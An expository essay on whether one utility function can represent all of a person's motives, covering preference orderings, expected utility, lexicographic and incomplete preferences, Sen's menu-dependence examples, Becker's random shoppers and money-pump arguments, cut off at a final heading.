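# Whether one utility function can represent all of an agent's motives, and the case for several behavioural functions

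## What a utility function is and what it is said to represent

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to the options an agent might choose, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher. Mainstream economics usually describes a person by one such function and predicts that she will choose the available option with the highest number. That function has to reflect everything that matters to her, including comfort, money, her friends' welfare, a promise she made last week, and the rules of her club. Critics, mostly economists and philosophers, doubt that a single function can represent all of this. Some give a person two utility functions. Others describe several decision-makers inside one person, or replace maximisation with different rules for different situations. Much of the disagreement depends on what a utility function is, and it represents less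 than the word "utility" suggests.

### Rankings and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses an example with three holiday destinations: Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A traveller might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking is complete, because for any two of the cities she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is also transitive, because if she ranks one city at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, then she ranks the first at least as high as the third. A ranking with both properties is called a preference ordering. A utility function for it is any assignment of numbers u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when she ranks x at least as high as y. Giving Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3 is one such assignment, and giving them 0, 5 and 5,000 is another.

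Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally correct, as the economists Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. Let f be an increasing function, one that gives a larger output for a larger input. Then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x ranks at least as high as y. So the gaps and ratios between the numbers carry no information. Labelling Cardiff 3 and Amsterdam 1 doesn't mean that Cardiff is three times as good, since labelling them 5,000 and 0 would be equally correct.

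A preference ordering over finitely many options always has a utility function, and the proof shows how to build one. The first step is to find the lowest-ranked option by going through the options one at a time and keeping the lowest so far. This works because completeness means that every comparison has an answer, and transitivity means that a new lowest option also ranks below everything the old one ranked below. The lowest option and any tied with it get the number 1, the lowest of the remaining options get 2, and so on until every option has a number.

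Both conditions are doing real work here. If the traveller preferred Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no numbers do. If she could not compare Bangkok with Cardiff at all, any numbers would impose a comparison she does not make. (With infinitely many options, even a complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function.)

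An agent need not know the numbers that a utility function assigns to options, let alone want more of them. The philosopher of economics Hausman stresses in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that utility marks an option's place in a ranking and is not a further good that people pursue alongside health or a faster internet connection. When economists say that people maximise utility, they mean only that people rank no feasible option above the one they choose.

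### Choices under risk

Utilities that only rank options are no use for comparing gambles. Suppose one coin flip leads to an option with utility 2 or 4, for an average of 3, while another leads to one with utility 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5. If the 5 is relabelled as 10, the options stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher average, at 5.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave conditions in 1944 under which such averages do mean something. The agent now ranks lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Their axioms require that this ranking be complete and transitive, and add two more demands:

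- Continuity: if Bangkok lies between Amsterdam and Cardiff, then some lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

An agent who meets all four conditions has a utility function u and ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The axioms also suggest how to measure u. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If Amsterdam and Cardiff are instead assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok's utility is 4. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but nothing else is, so on every permitted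 scale the difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

The axioms don't support the conclusion that the traveller would gain three times as much from the first step. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square every number on the scale and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of her utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is more convenient for describing gambles, but that is no evidence that it measures how good anything is for her.

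### How the word changed its meaning

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness, as Broome (1999) notes in *'Utility'*. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", all of which he treated as the same thing. But he also distinguished different kinds of pleasure and pain. *The transformations of utility theory* (Witt, 2016) counts fourteen sorts of pleasure and twelve of pain in his 1789 book, each varying in intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time.

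William Stanley Jevons took Bentham's term "utility" into economics in 1871. He wanted to apply differential calculus to it, which he couldn't do with a long catalogue of pleasures, so he treated utility as a single compound feeling and wrote it as one variable, u. On Witt's telling, economics gave up the variety of motives for the sake of the mathematics. This history gives some support to people who want the variety back, but Jevons discarded only the catalogue. Bentham already believed that pleasures and pains could be added up and balanced against each other to give a single total.

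Later economists changed the meaning of "utility" again, from an object's tendency to produce good to the good itself, so that a person's utility came to mean how well off she is. From the 1930s they also began to leave feelings out of their theories. Paul Samuelson tried in 1938 to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from consistent choices alone, and textbooks now start from axioms about preference and derive utility from them.

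Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists still use "utility" both in its older sense, for a person's good, and for the value of a function that represents her preferences. In the second sense, "people maximise utility" is true by definition of anyone who has a preference ordering and acts on it, but in the older sense it is a bold and doubtful claim about human nature. For example, a father who skips dinner so that his daughter can eat is doing what he most prefers, even though going hungry is bad for him.

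Broome thinks the double meaning has led to mistakes. Suppose the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours she spends on philosophy. If expected utility measured her good, one hour for certain would be no better for her than an even gamble between two hours and none. That seems implausible, and he suspects economists accepted it mainly because they used one word for both ideas. He allows that a better argument for it appeared later.

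### Three claims about maximising

The statement that an agent maximises a utility function can mean three things. The representation claim is that some utility function describes the agent's choices. The explanation claim is that the function explains why she makes them. The normative claim is that behaviour is rational only if it maximises a utility function. People often shift between these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

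A utility function can represent an agent's choices only if they are consistent. Suppose she picks x from a menu that also contains y. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she never pick y without also picking x from any menu containing both. If her choices across all menus obey this rule, then there is a complete and transitive ranking whose top items on each menu are exactly the ones she picks. Consistency can be tested, and people often give inconsistent answers. Osborne and Rubinstein used an online questionnaire to ask about 1,300 people to make 36 pairwise comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15% gave answers that never violated transitivity, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Some of the inconsistency arose because one package appeared twice with its features listed in a different order. The answers were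 stated preferences in a questionnaire that Osborne and Rubinstein call exhausting, so they don't show how people behave when their choices have real consequences, but they do show that transitivity is a substantive assumption.

Even a utility function that fits an agent's choices perfectly may not explain them. If an economist gives Cardiff a 3 because the traveller goes there, the 3 can't be the reason for the trip. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage accepted this in 1948, holding that people behave *as if* they calculated expected utilities, whether or not they calculate anything. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, presents the objection that utility, read as a mere measure of choice, cannot identify what causes an action and gives little guidance in new situations. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers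 typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as representations. He prefers the psychological reading for describing people, but thinks that normative uses need the representational one.

Hausman sides with the psychological reading and uses Romeo to show that choices alone do not reveal preferences. Romeo could have eloped with Juliet, but he takes poison because he falsely believes she is dead. Someone who looked only at his choice would wrongly conclude that he prefers death to eloping. Preferences lead to choices only together with beliefs, so anyone inferring either from choices has to assume something about the other.

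Another of his examples illustrates the central dispute over motives. Bonnie would love to go out with her friends, but she has promised to babysit and stays home. In everyday speech, she preferred to go out but kept her promise. An economist would say that she preferred to stay home because she had promised. The same utility function fits her choice under both descriptions. They differ on whether the promise competes with her preferences or is already part of them, and her choice does not show which is correct.

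The holiday questionnaire does not refute the normative claim. As Hausman observes, people also get sums wrong, and that does not refute arithmetic. But the mathematics does not establish the claim either. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's cannot justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility. This seems logically right, because the theorem concerns agents who satisfy the axioms, and we need a separate argument to show that anyone ought to satisfy them.

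### Behavioural functions

A behavioural function is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action. The term covers both maximising and its alternatives, so that they can be compared. "Rank the available options and take the top one" is a behavioural function, and so are "do what you did last time" and "keep your promises, and otherwise please yourself".

A utility function can fit the results of a rule that doesn't mention utility. Someone who always books the city that comes first in the alphabet will choose Amsterdam over Bangkok and Bangkok over Cardiff, as if maximising a function with values 3, 2 and 1. But someone who always books the city that comes second will pick Bangkok when offered all three, and Cardiff when offered only Bangkok and Cardiff. These choices break the weak axiom, and no utility function over the three cities will produce them.

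Economists already work with models of this kind. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, describes "heuristic" models in which people choose by simple rules, without any maximisation. Their advocates say that these models, unlike utility models, describe what goes on in people's heads. Moscati argues that the procedures are too demanding for real decision-makers to carry out, even unconsciously, so these too are only as-if models. If he is right, replacing a utility function with a set of rules doesn't automatically give a better explanation, and the rules need evidence of their own.

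### A game in which the motives matter

The prisoner's dilemma is a good place to see all this at work. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950; the story about prisoners and confessions came afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a friendlier version. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to give their cap away (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Say that a player's own cap is worth 1 to its owner and the other cap is worth 3. Rose's gain comes first in each cell:

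| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Rose defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bill defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, defecting leaves her better off by 1, and the same is true for Bill. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

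The numbers here are each player's personal gains, not utilities in the representational sense. If they were utilities that already covered everything Rose cares about, cooperating would contradict her own ranking, and no other motive would be left to explain it.

She may have any of several motives for cooperating. She may be fond of Bill. Suppose she counts each unit of his gain as worth a fraction *a* of her own. Cooperating beats defecting against a cooperative Bill if 3 + 3*a* > 4, and against a defecting Bill if 4*a* > 1 + *a*. Both conditions reduce to *a* > 1/3, so a moderate affection is enough. Or she may feel bound by a promise. A modeller can add a bonus for keeping her word, and any bonus above 1 is enough to make her cooperate. She may be loyal to the two of them as a group and look at their combined gain, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Or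 she may give out of habit when someone needs something, without comparing gains.

For this one decision, a single function can represent any of these motives, or all of them together, because it only has to rank cooperating above defecting. But the motives can lead to different choices when the situation changes. Suppose Rose learns that Bill no longer likes red, so her cap is now worthless to him. Affection no longer gives her a reason to hand it over, but she may still do so out of habit, and a promise may still bind her. This is roughly where the economist Amartya Sen thought the trouble for a single function begins.

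## When a single utility function exists and when it does not

Every preference ordering, meaning a complete and transitive ranking, has a utility function if the options are finite in number. So if no utility function represents a person's preferences, the person either faces infinitely many options or has no preference ordering. Both cases can arise with the motives that interest critics of the single function. Someone who puts duty strictly before pleasure has a preference ordering, but it may have no utility function when there are infinitely many options. Someone torn between two careers may have no complete ranking. Someone with good table manners may rank two slices of cake differently depending on what else is on the plate.

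### Duty first, then pleasure

Suppose Bonnie would love to go out but has promised to babysit, and she puts duty before everything else. She scores each option for duty, d, and pleasure, p. She prefers the option with the higher d, however low its p, and compares p only when the options have equal d. Mathematicians call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

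Her ranking is complete and transitive, so it is a preference ordering. But if d and p can each be any number from 0 to 1, no utility function represents it. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic argument in 1954. Suppose a utility function u represented her ranking.

1. At any level of duty d, Bonnie prefers the most pleasant option to the least pleasant one, so u(d, 1) > u(d, 0). These two numbers mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
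2. Every such interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one and call it q(d).
3. At any higher level of duty d′, even the least pleasant option beats the most pleasant option at d, so u(d′, 0) > u(d, 1). The interval for d′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for d, and q(d′) > q(d).
4. So every level of duty has a rational number of its own. But one can arrange the rational numbers in an endless list, first, second, third and so on, and no such list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are more levels of duty than rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

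With finitely many options, there are more than enough rational numbers. If Bonnie scores both duty and pleasure in whole numbers from 0 to 10, then u = 11d + p represents her ranking, because one more point of duty adds 11 and pleasure can offset at most 10. Pleasure can also vary continuously, as long as duty comes in steps. For example, 2d + p works if d is a whole number and p is any number between 0 and 1.

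Debreu's argument is a weak objection to using utility functions for everyday choices, because nobody can tell infinitely many levels of duty apart. It also leaves Bonnie's ranking intact, so a theorist who believes that all of Bonnie's motives fit into one ranking can accept the argument and give up only representing that ranking with numbers.

The problem returns under risk, even with only three outcomes. In the best, Bonnie keeps her promise and gets a pizza. In the middle one, she keeps her promise but gets no pizza, and in the worst she breaks it. Someone offers her a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of the best outcome and a 0.0001% chance of the worst. If duty strictly comes first, she turns it down and takes the middle outcome for certain, and she would do the same however small the chance of breaking her promise. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, since no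 gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good to her as the middle one. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle some m below 1, then any gamble with a chance of the best outcome greater than m has a higher expected utility than the middle, so no choice of m ranks the middle outcome above every such gamble. Other ways of assigning numbers to gambles fail too, because probabilities form a continuum and Debreu's argument applies to them.

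But risk also makes it harder to believe that anyone has such a ranking. Suppose the prettier road to the babysitting job carries a one-in-a-billion greater chance of a breakdown that would make Bonnie miss the job. If getting there had strict priority, she could not take that road. In *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, the economist Alan Isaac (1997) allows for values with strict priority but doubts that they matter much. He also notes that the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, a leading advocate of treating morality as a separate source of value, conceded that people are less likely to honour a moral commitment when doing so requires a large sacrifice. Such people weigh duty against other things, so a single function may well represent them.

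### Careers that a person cannot rank

A graduate has offers from a law firm and an orchestra. After long thought, she prefers neither. She may be indifferent, meaning she ranks the jobs exactly equal, or she may have no ranking of them.

Philosophers use a small improvement to tell indifference from incomplete preferences. Suppose the law firm raises its salary offer by $1,000, and she prefers the improved law job to the original one, so u(law with raise) > u(law). If she had been indifferent between the original law job and the orchestra, so that u(law) = u(orchestra), she would now have to prefer the improved law job to the orchestra. But many people in her position would feel as torn as before. If she does, that suggests she was not indifferent and her preferences are incomplete. The test isn't conclusive, because she may have a ranking that she hasn't worked out yet.

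Someone undecided between two jobs must still take one or neither, and her choice will not show that she ranked that option higher. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, find an early hint of this problem in Pascal's argument for believing in God, where he tells the undecided reader, "Yes; but you must wager. It is not optional."

A fuller record of her choices would reveal the gap, though. Suppose she says which offers she would accept from each menu. From the original law job and the orchestra, she would accept either. If the improved law job is also available, she would accept that or the orchestra, but not the original law job. No single utility function can produce this pattern, because it breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. She would accept the original law job when the orchestra was available, so the axiom requires her to accept it whenever both are on the menu and she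 would accept the orchestra.

Several functions together can represent the graduate's motives. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 upwards, the law job scores 8 for money and 3 for interest, and the orchestra scores 3 for money and 8 for interest. The raise lifts the law job's money score to 9. The graduate is sure that money and interest both matter, but she can say only that neither counts more than twice as much as the other. Two functions capture these extremes, one counting money double and the other counting interest double.

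| | Money double | Interest double | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 19 | 14 | 16.5 |
| **Law with raise** | 21 | 15 | 18 |
| **Orchestra** | 14 | 19 | 16.5 |

The rule is that one option is at least as good as another exactly when both functions give it at least as high a number. Both functions rank the law job higher with the raise than without it. But they rank law and the orchestra in opposite orders, with or without the raise, so she has no ranking between those two. If a larger raise brought the money score to 13, the law job would tie with the orchestra on the second function and score much higher on the first, so it would rank above the orchestra. If the money score fell to 5.5, the orchestra would rank higher. Between those scores, the theory predicts only that she won't take a job when she could have the same job at a higher salary.

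Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that this method works quite generally for gambles. They dropped completeness and kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. For any agent who meets these conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that she ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first gamble at least as high an expected utility as the second.

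Economists had been able to do without completeness for much longer. As Blume and Easley mention, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962. Aumann kept a single function. Whenever the agent prefers one gamble to another, the function gives the preferred one a higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not always mean that she has a preference. The last column of the table is a function of this kind. It correctly puts the improved law job above the original. It also puts the improved law job above the orchestra, although the graduate does not rank those two, so anyone who used the column to predict her choices would be too confident.

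The functions in such a set need not represent separate motives. The graduate's two functions include both money and interest, differing only in the weights. So the theorem shows how to describe gaps in a ranking, but gives no reason to think a person has one utility function for each thing she cares about.

### Utility as a list

Sen (1981), in *Plural Utility*, treated utility as a vector, which is a list of separate quantities with no built-in total. He returned to the idea in two Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985), where he observed that economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or choice. He added that pleasure may itself be a list, with entries for different states of mind and different causes.

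These quantities can change independently. Sen describes a poor, overworked and ill man whom religion or propaganda has made content with his life. He is happy, but he may be getting very little of what he has reason to want. Someone can also coherently say that she still values a thing she has learned to be happy without.

Another of Sen's examples shows that even when a person has a single ranking of goods, her satisfaction can fall while she moves up that ranking. Suppose a woman ranks a large basket of goods above a small one in both years, but gets less satisfaction from everything in the second year. The small basket would give her 8 units of satisfaction in the first year and 4 in the second, and the large one would give her 10 and then 6. She gets the small basket in the first year and the large one in the second. By her own unchanging ranking, she is better off in the second year,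 but her satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 6. A utility function can represent her ranking, but it doesn't measure this fall.

Sen first compares two lists by what he calls the dominance partial ordering, which ranks one life above another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. If each life has more of something, the ordering doesn't rank them. This is more cautious than the graduate's rule, because under dominance alone no salary could put the law job above the orchestra, which is more interesting. Sen thinks dominance settles many comparisons but is very unlikely to settle every one people want to make, so they also need some idea of how much each thing matters.

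If a person has an exact weight for every entry on her list, she can add up the weighted entries to get a single utility function. A shopper who cares about both price and taste, for example, can usually still put her options in one ranking. So having several values does not by itself rule out a single utility function. No such function exists only if the person has no settled way of trading her values off, like the graduate, or if she refuses to trade them at all and has infinitely many options, as in Debreu's case.

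### The second-largest slice

Some people can compare any two options and still have no utility function, because their comparisons depend on the menu. In an example that Isaac takes from Sen, a person offered cake always chooses the second-largest piece, since convention says that one should never pick the largest. Her choices look like this:

| Slices on the plate | She takes |
|---|---|
| Small, medium | Small |
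| Small, medium, large | Medium |
| Small, medium, large, huge | Large |

The first row requires u(small) > u(medium), and the second requires u(medium) > u(small). No function over slices can satisfy both.

The cake eater breaks a condition known by names including Chernoff's condition, property alpha and contraction consistency. If someone chooses an option from a large menu, she should still choose it when other options are removed. The cake eater picks the medium slice when there are three, but not when the host takes the large one away. Baccelli (2013) points out in *Le comportement et le concept de choix* that she breaks the condition again every time a bigger slice is added. The condition is very weak, and even the undecided graduate satisfies it.

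Yet nothing seems wrong with the cake eater, who wants as much cake as she can politely have and gets it every time. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of consistency within choices alone is "essentially confused". On his view, we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

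Some of Sen's examples are weaker than others. In one, a man accepts an invitation to tea from a slight acquaintance, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the longer menu. Baccelli objects that the order of events matters. Once the guest has heard about the cocaine, he will turn down the tea even if the host withdraws the cocaine, so his choices are no longer inconsistent. The objection seems to me logically right only if a choice function describes what someone would choose with all the information already in hand, and Baccelli accepts that one could read it differently. The cake example avoids the problem, because the cake eater learns nothing from the extra slice.

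### Redescribing the slices

An economist can restore a utility function by changing how the options are described. Baccelli describes the slices by rank. The cake eater then takes "the second-largest slice" from every plate, which satisfies Chernoff's condition and can still be tested, since she might one day take the third-largest. But ranking ignores how large the slices are, so a plate with slices of 100 and 120 grams becomes the same menu as a plate with slices of 10 and 500 grams, and the theory predicts that she will be equally polite at both.

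Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura still describe the slices by size, but they first remove whatever the norm forbids, in this case the largest slice, and then let the person maximise over the rest. The cake eater then has an ordinary utility function that rises with size. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, object that this assumes people never break a norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango from the tray, though he would politely leave the last pear.

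Their own method allows for such lapses. They treat the same slice on two plates as two different options if the difference between the plates matters to the person's norm, and as one option otherwise. "Medium slice, the largest on the plate" and "medium slice, not the largest" are then separate options and can have different utilities. Suppose the slices weigh 100, 120 and 140 grams, and the cake eater values each at its weight, minus 30 if it is the largest. With only the small and medium slices on the plate, she compares 100 with 90 and takes the small one. With all three, she compares 100, 120 and 110 and takes the medium one. But with only the small and large slices, she compares 100 with 110 and takes the large one, breaking the norm. Bossert and Suzumura's version predicts that she would take the small one, so offering her just those two slices would test which prediction is right.

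One could go further and make the entire menu part of each option. "Medium slice from a plate of two" and "medium slice from a plate of three" would then be different options. No option would appear on more than one menu, so no two choices could conflict. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe, it becomes logically impossible to break the consistency conditions, and the conditions are no longer interesting. A utility function would exist for any behaviour, but we could not use the cake eater's choices from a hundred plates to predict the next choice.

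Isaac describes the same limit in terms of the person's surroundings. If they only change which actions are available to her, a function U(a) of her actions is enough. If her choices are consistent once we hold the surroundings e fixed, we can use U(a; e). U(a; e) stops being helpful when e has to include the menu itself, or when nobody can observe the features that matter. It is easy to see which slice is the largest, but a firm that follows Isaac's maxim "maximize profits within the spirit of the law" is much harder to model, because an economist would have to know how people in that time and place understand the law's spirit.

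Choosing a good description of a person's options therefore requires some knowledge of her motives. When her choices look inconsistent, she may be incoherent, or the economist may have described her options badly, and the choices alone don't show which. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think this supports Sen, even though they have shown how to repair his examples. Baccelli largely agrees. He imagines a twin who makes the same choices as a polite guest but cares nothing for manners, so only the guest's choices make sense.

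### Trade-offs that shift with the position

The computer modeller Bruce Edmonds thinks that some agents have no stable trade-offs for a utility function to represent. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* begins with an agent who wants both income and love and has no meaningful way to convert one into the other. Edmonds calls it circular to infer the exchange rate from whatever the agent ends up choosing. A utility function is supposed to explain and predict choices, so a rate inferred from one choice is useful only if it helps explain or predict another.

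Edmonds's main example is chess. Early in a game, players cannot work out which moves lead to a win, so they judge positions by rough indicators, such as the number of pieces they have, how far their pawns have advanced, how many central squares they control and how much time they have left. The importance of each indicator changes with the position and the opponent. A player might give up a pawn for control of two central squares in one position and refuse the same exchange in another. Fixed weights could not explain both choices, because two squares would have to be worth both more and less than a pawn. Edmonds infers that the trade-off results from her deliberation and does not motivate it.

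This rules out fixed weights, but a utility function doesn't need them. It only has to give each position a number, and the value of a central square can depend on where the other pieces stand. Chess programs have long scored positions this way, with weights that change between the opening and the endgame. Chess also has a single final goal, and the indicators are clues to the chance of winning, so they are less like income and love than Edmonds's argument requires.

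Edmonds also makes the stronger claim that a player's trade-off might differ between two matches even when the position and the opponent are the same. He offers no games as evidence, and a player might vary her moves for other reasons, such as being tired or wanting to be unpredictable. But if her priorities do change in this way, no function of the position and the opponent can represent her. An observer could keep a single function by adding the date of the match to the description of each position, but could not then use it to predict her play in future matches.

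## Whether only maximising behaviour is rational

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker wrote that economists had largely stopped arguing about what "rational" meant, and that nearly everyone now took it to mean "consistent maximisation of a well-ordered function", such as utility or profit. The graduate who cannot rank a law firm against an orchestra is irrational by this definition, because no utility function represents her preferences. In a footnote in *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of his article, Becker adds that he will call any departure from maximising utility irrational, and that he doesn't need a more philosophical definition for his purposes.

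Showing that the graduate is making a mistake requires an argument for the normative claim, not just a definition. Becker's own article shows why the success of economic predictions doesn't provide that argument.

### Random shoppers and regular markets

Economists predict that people buy less of a good when its price rises, provided they get enough extra income to make up for the lost purchasing power. Becker says that market data almost always confirm this. He then shows that shoppers who maximise nothing would produce the same pattern.

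Suppose many shoppers have $100 each to spend on apples and pears, which both cost $5 a bag. Each shopper divides her money at random, with every division equally likely. On average they spend $50 on each fruit and buy ten bags of each. Apples then go up to $10 a bag, and we raise everyone's income to $150 so that they can still afford the average basket. The shoppers still divide their money at random, so on average they spend $75 on each fruit, which buys 7.5 bags of apples and 15 of pears. They buy fewer apples, as the theory of rational choice predicts.

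The random divisions needn't be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. If a shopper spends a random share α of her income I on apples at price p, she buys αI/p bags. Average purchases are the average share times I/p, which falls as p rises. A utility maximiser who always spends the average share on apples would buy the same amount. In the example, the random shoppers buy on average what one person would buy to maximise the product of her bags of apples and her bags of pears.

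Becker also considers households that buy what they bought before whenever they can. Suppose they start out spread evenly along the old budget line, from no apples to 20 bags. After the price and income changes, households that used to buy ten bags or fewer can still afford their old baskets and keep them. The others, which used to buy 15 bags on average, have to change. No household can now buy more than 15, so their average falls unless they all spend all their money on apples.

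An individual household need not buy less of a good when its price rises. A random shopper may buy more apples after the price goes up, and a habitual one may not react. Households as a group still tend to buy less because everyone's budget is limited. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes Becker's conclusion that the main evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational equally supports the claim that they behave "as if" they were irrational.

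The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not eliminated rationality. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner objected partly that Becker's consumers still take prices as given. This raises a fair question about where the prices come from, but it doesn't let us infer that shoppers are rational because they buy less when prices rise. Others have used Becker's model to support "as if" arguments for rational choice theory, as Moscati and Tubaro report in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*. The blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) asks instead why anyone would keep an assumption after showing that it is superfluous.

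DesRoches and Wells, in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, read Becker more charitably. On their account, he wanted a concept of rationality for markets, and both his critics and his allies were wrong to apply it to individuals. If they are right, his definition does not support the claim that each person ought to maximise.

### How a cycle costs money

A better argument for the normative claim is that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an example from 1955. A new professor has a contract to be a full professor at $5,000 a year (A). She could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She would give up $500 for a grander title, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 is too much to give up, so she prefers C to A.

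The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She prefers the new contract each time. After three swaps she has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

If she knows all three offers in advance, she can avoid this. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 less. She prefers to refuse the second offer and keep C. She therefore accepts only the first offer, paying $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

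Gustafsson changes the offers so that thinking ahead no longer protects her. First, the dean offers to leave her alone with contract A if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B free of charge, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C free of charge. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation. Suppose that $20 is too little to change her preference for A over B. She works backwards from the last offer:

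| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accepts |
| Second | B | C, from the third offer | Accepts |
| First | A, minus $20 | B, from the second offer | Accepts |

She pays $20 to keep a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing three times. The argument also avoids a problem with some other money pumps, which assume that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Here, acting on her preferences ends the negotiation immediately, so the argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

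Most professors never meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations she happens to face. In the argument, the possible loss is therefore a sign that something is already wrong with cyclic preferences, even if they are unlikely to harm her.

Maximising utility does not guarantee freedom from money pumps, even in ordinary shopping. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) cites a theorem that a purchase record is free of money pumps exactly when some well-behaved function U exists such that each purchase maximises U minus the amount spent. Many ordinary utility maximisers fail this test. Suppose a shopper has $1 in a week when bread costs $1 a loaf, and she buys one loaf. The next week she has $4, bread costs $2 a loaf, and she buys two. Any utility function that rises with the amount of bread fits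 both purchases. She spent $5 on the three loaves, but would have spent $4 if she had bought two in the first week and one in the second. Her record therefore contains a money pump worth $1, even though she could not have afforded two loaves in the first week.

### How a gap in a ranking can cost money

The undecided graduate has no cycle in her preferences, but she may still lose money. Suppose she has the law firm's offer with the $1,000 raise. She doesn't prefer it to the orchestra, so she may switch to the orchestra. She doesn't prefer the orchestra to the law job without the raise, so she may then switch to that job, which leaves her $1,000 worse off than when she started.

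Nothing forces her to do this, since she could stay with the orchestra. Gustafsson also argues that she should never make the first switch. It can't get her anything that she prefers to the law job with the raise, and it may lead to something worse. He then designs a sequence of offers that turns this caution against her. She has the original law offer, and a recruiter tells her that he will make four proposals in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

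1. Keep the law job at $500 less.
2. Keep the law job at $1,000 less.
3. Take the orchestra job.
4. Take the orchestra job at $500 less.

None of these pay cuts is large enough to settle her choice between law and music, so she might accept or refuse the fourth proposal. If she refused the third, she might therefore end up in the orchestra at lower pay, and she could not get anything she prefers to the orchestra at full pay. So she would accept the third. At the second proposal she would be choosing between the law job at $1,000 less and the orchestra, and she might choose either. If she refused the first, she might therefore end up with the law job at $1,000 less, and she could not get anything she prefers to the law job at $500 less. So she accepts the first proposal and gives up $500 that she could have kept by refusing all four.

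Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on this argument, because they assume completeness. He also concedes that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument. It applies to people like Bonnie, who puts duty strictly before everything else. She would pay $100 to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking her promise, so someone could collect the fee while giving her almost nothing in return. But she gets a slightly better chance of keeping her promise, which is what she cares about most, so it seems wrong to say that she has paid for nothing.

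### Refusing to go backwards

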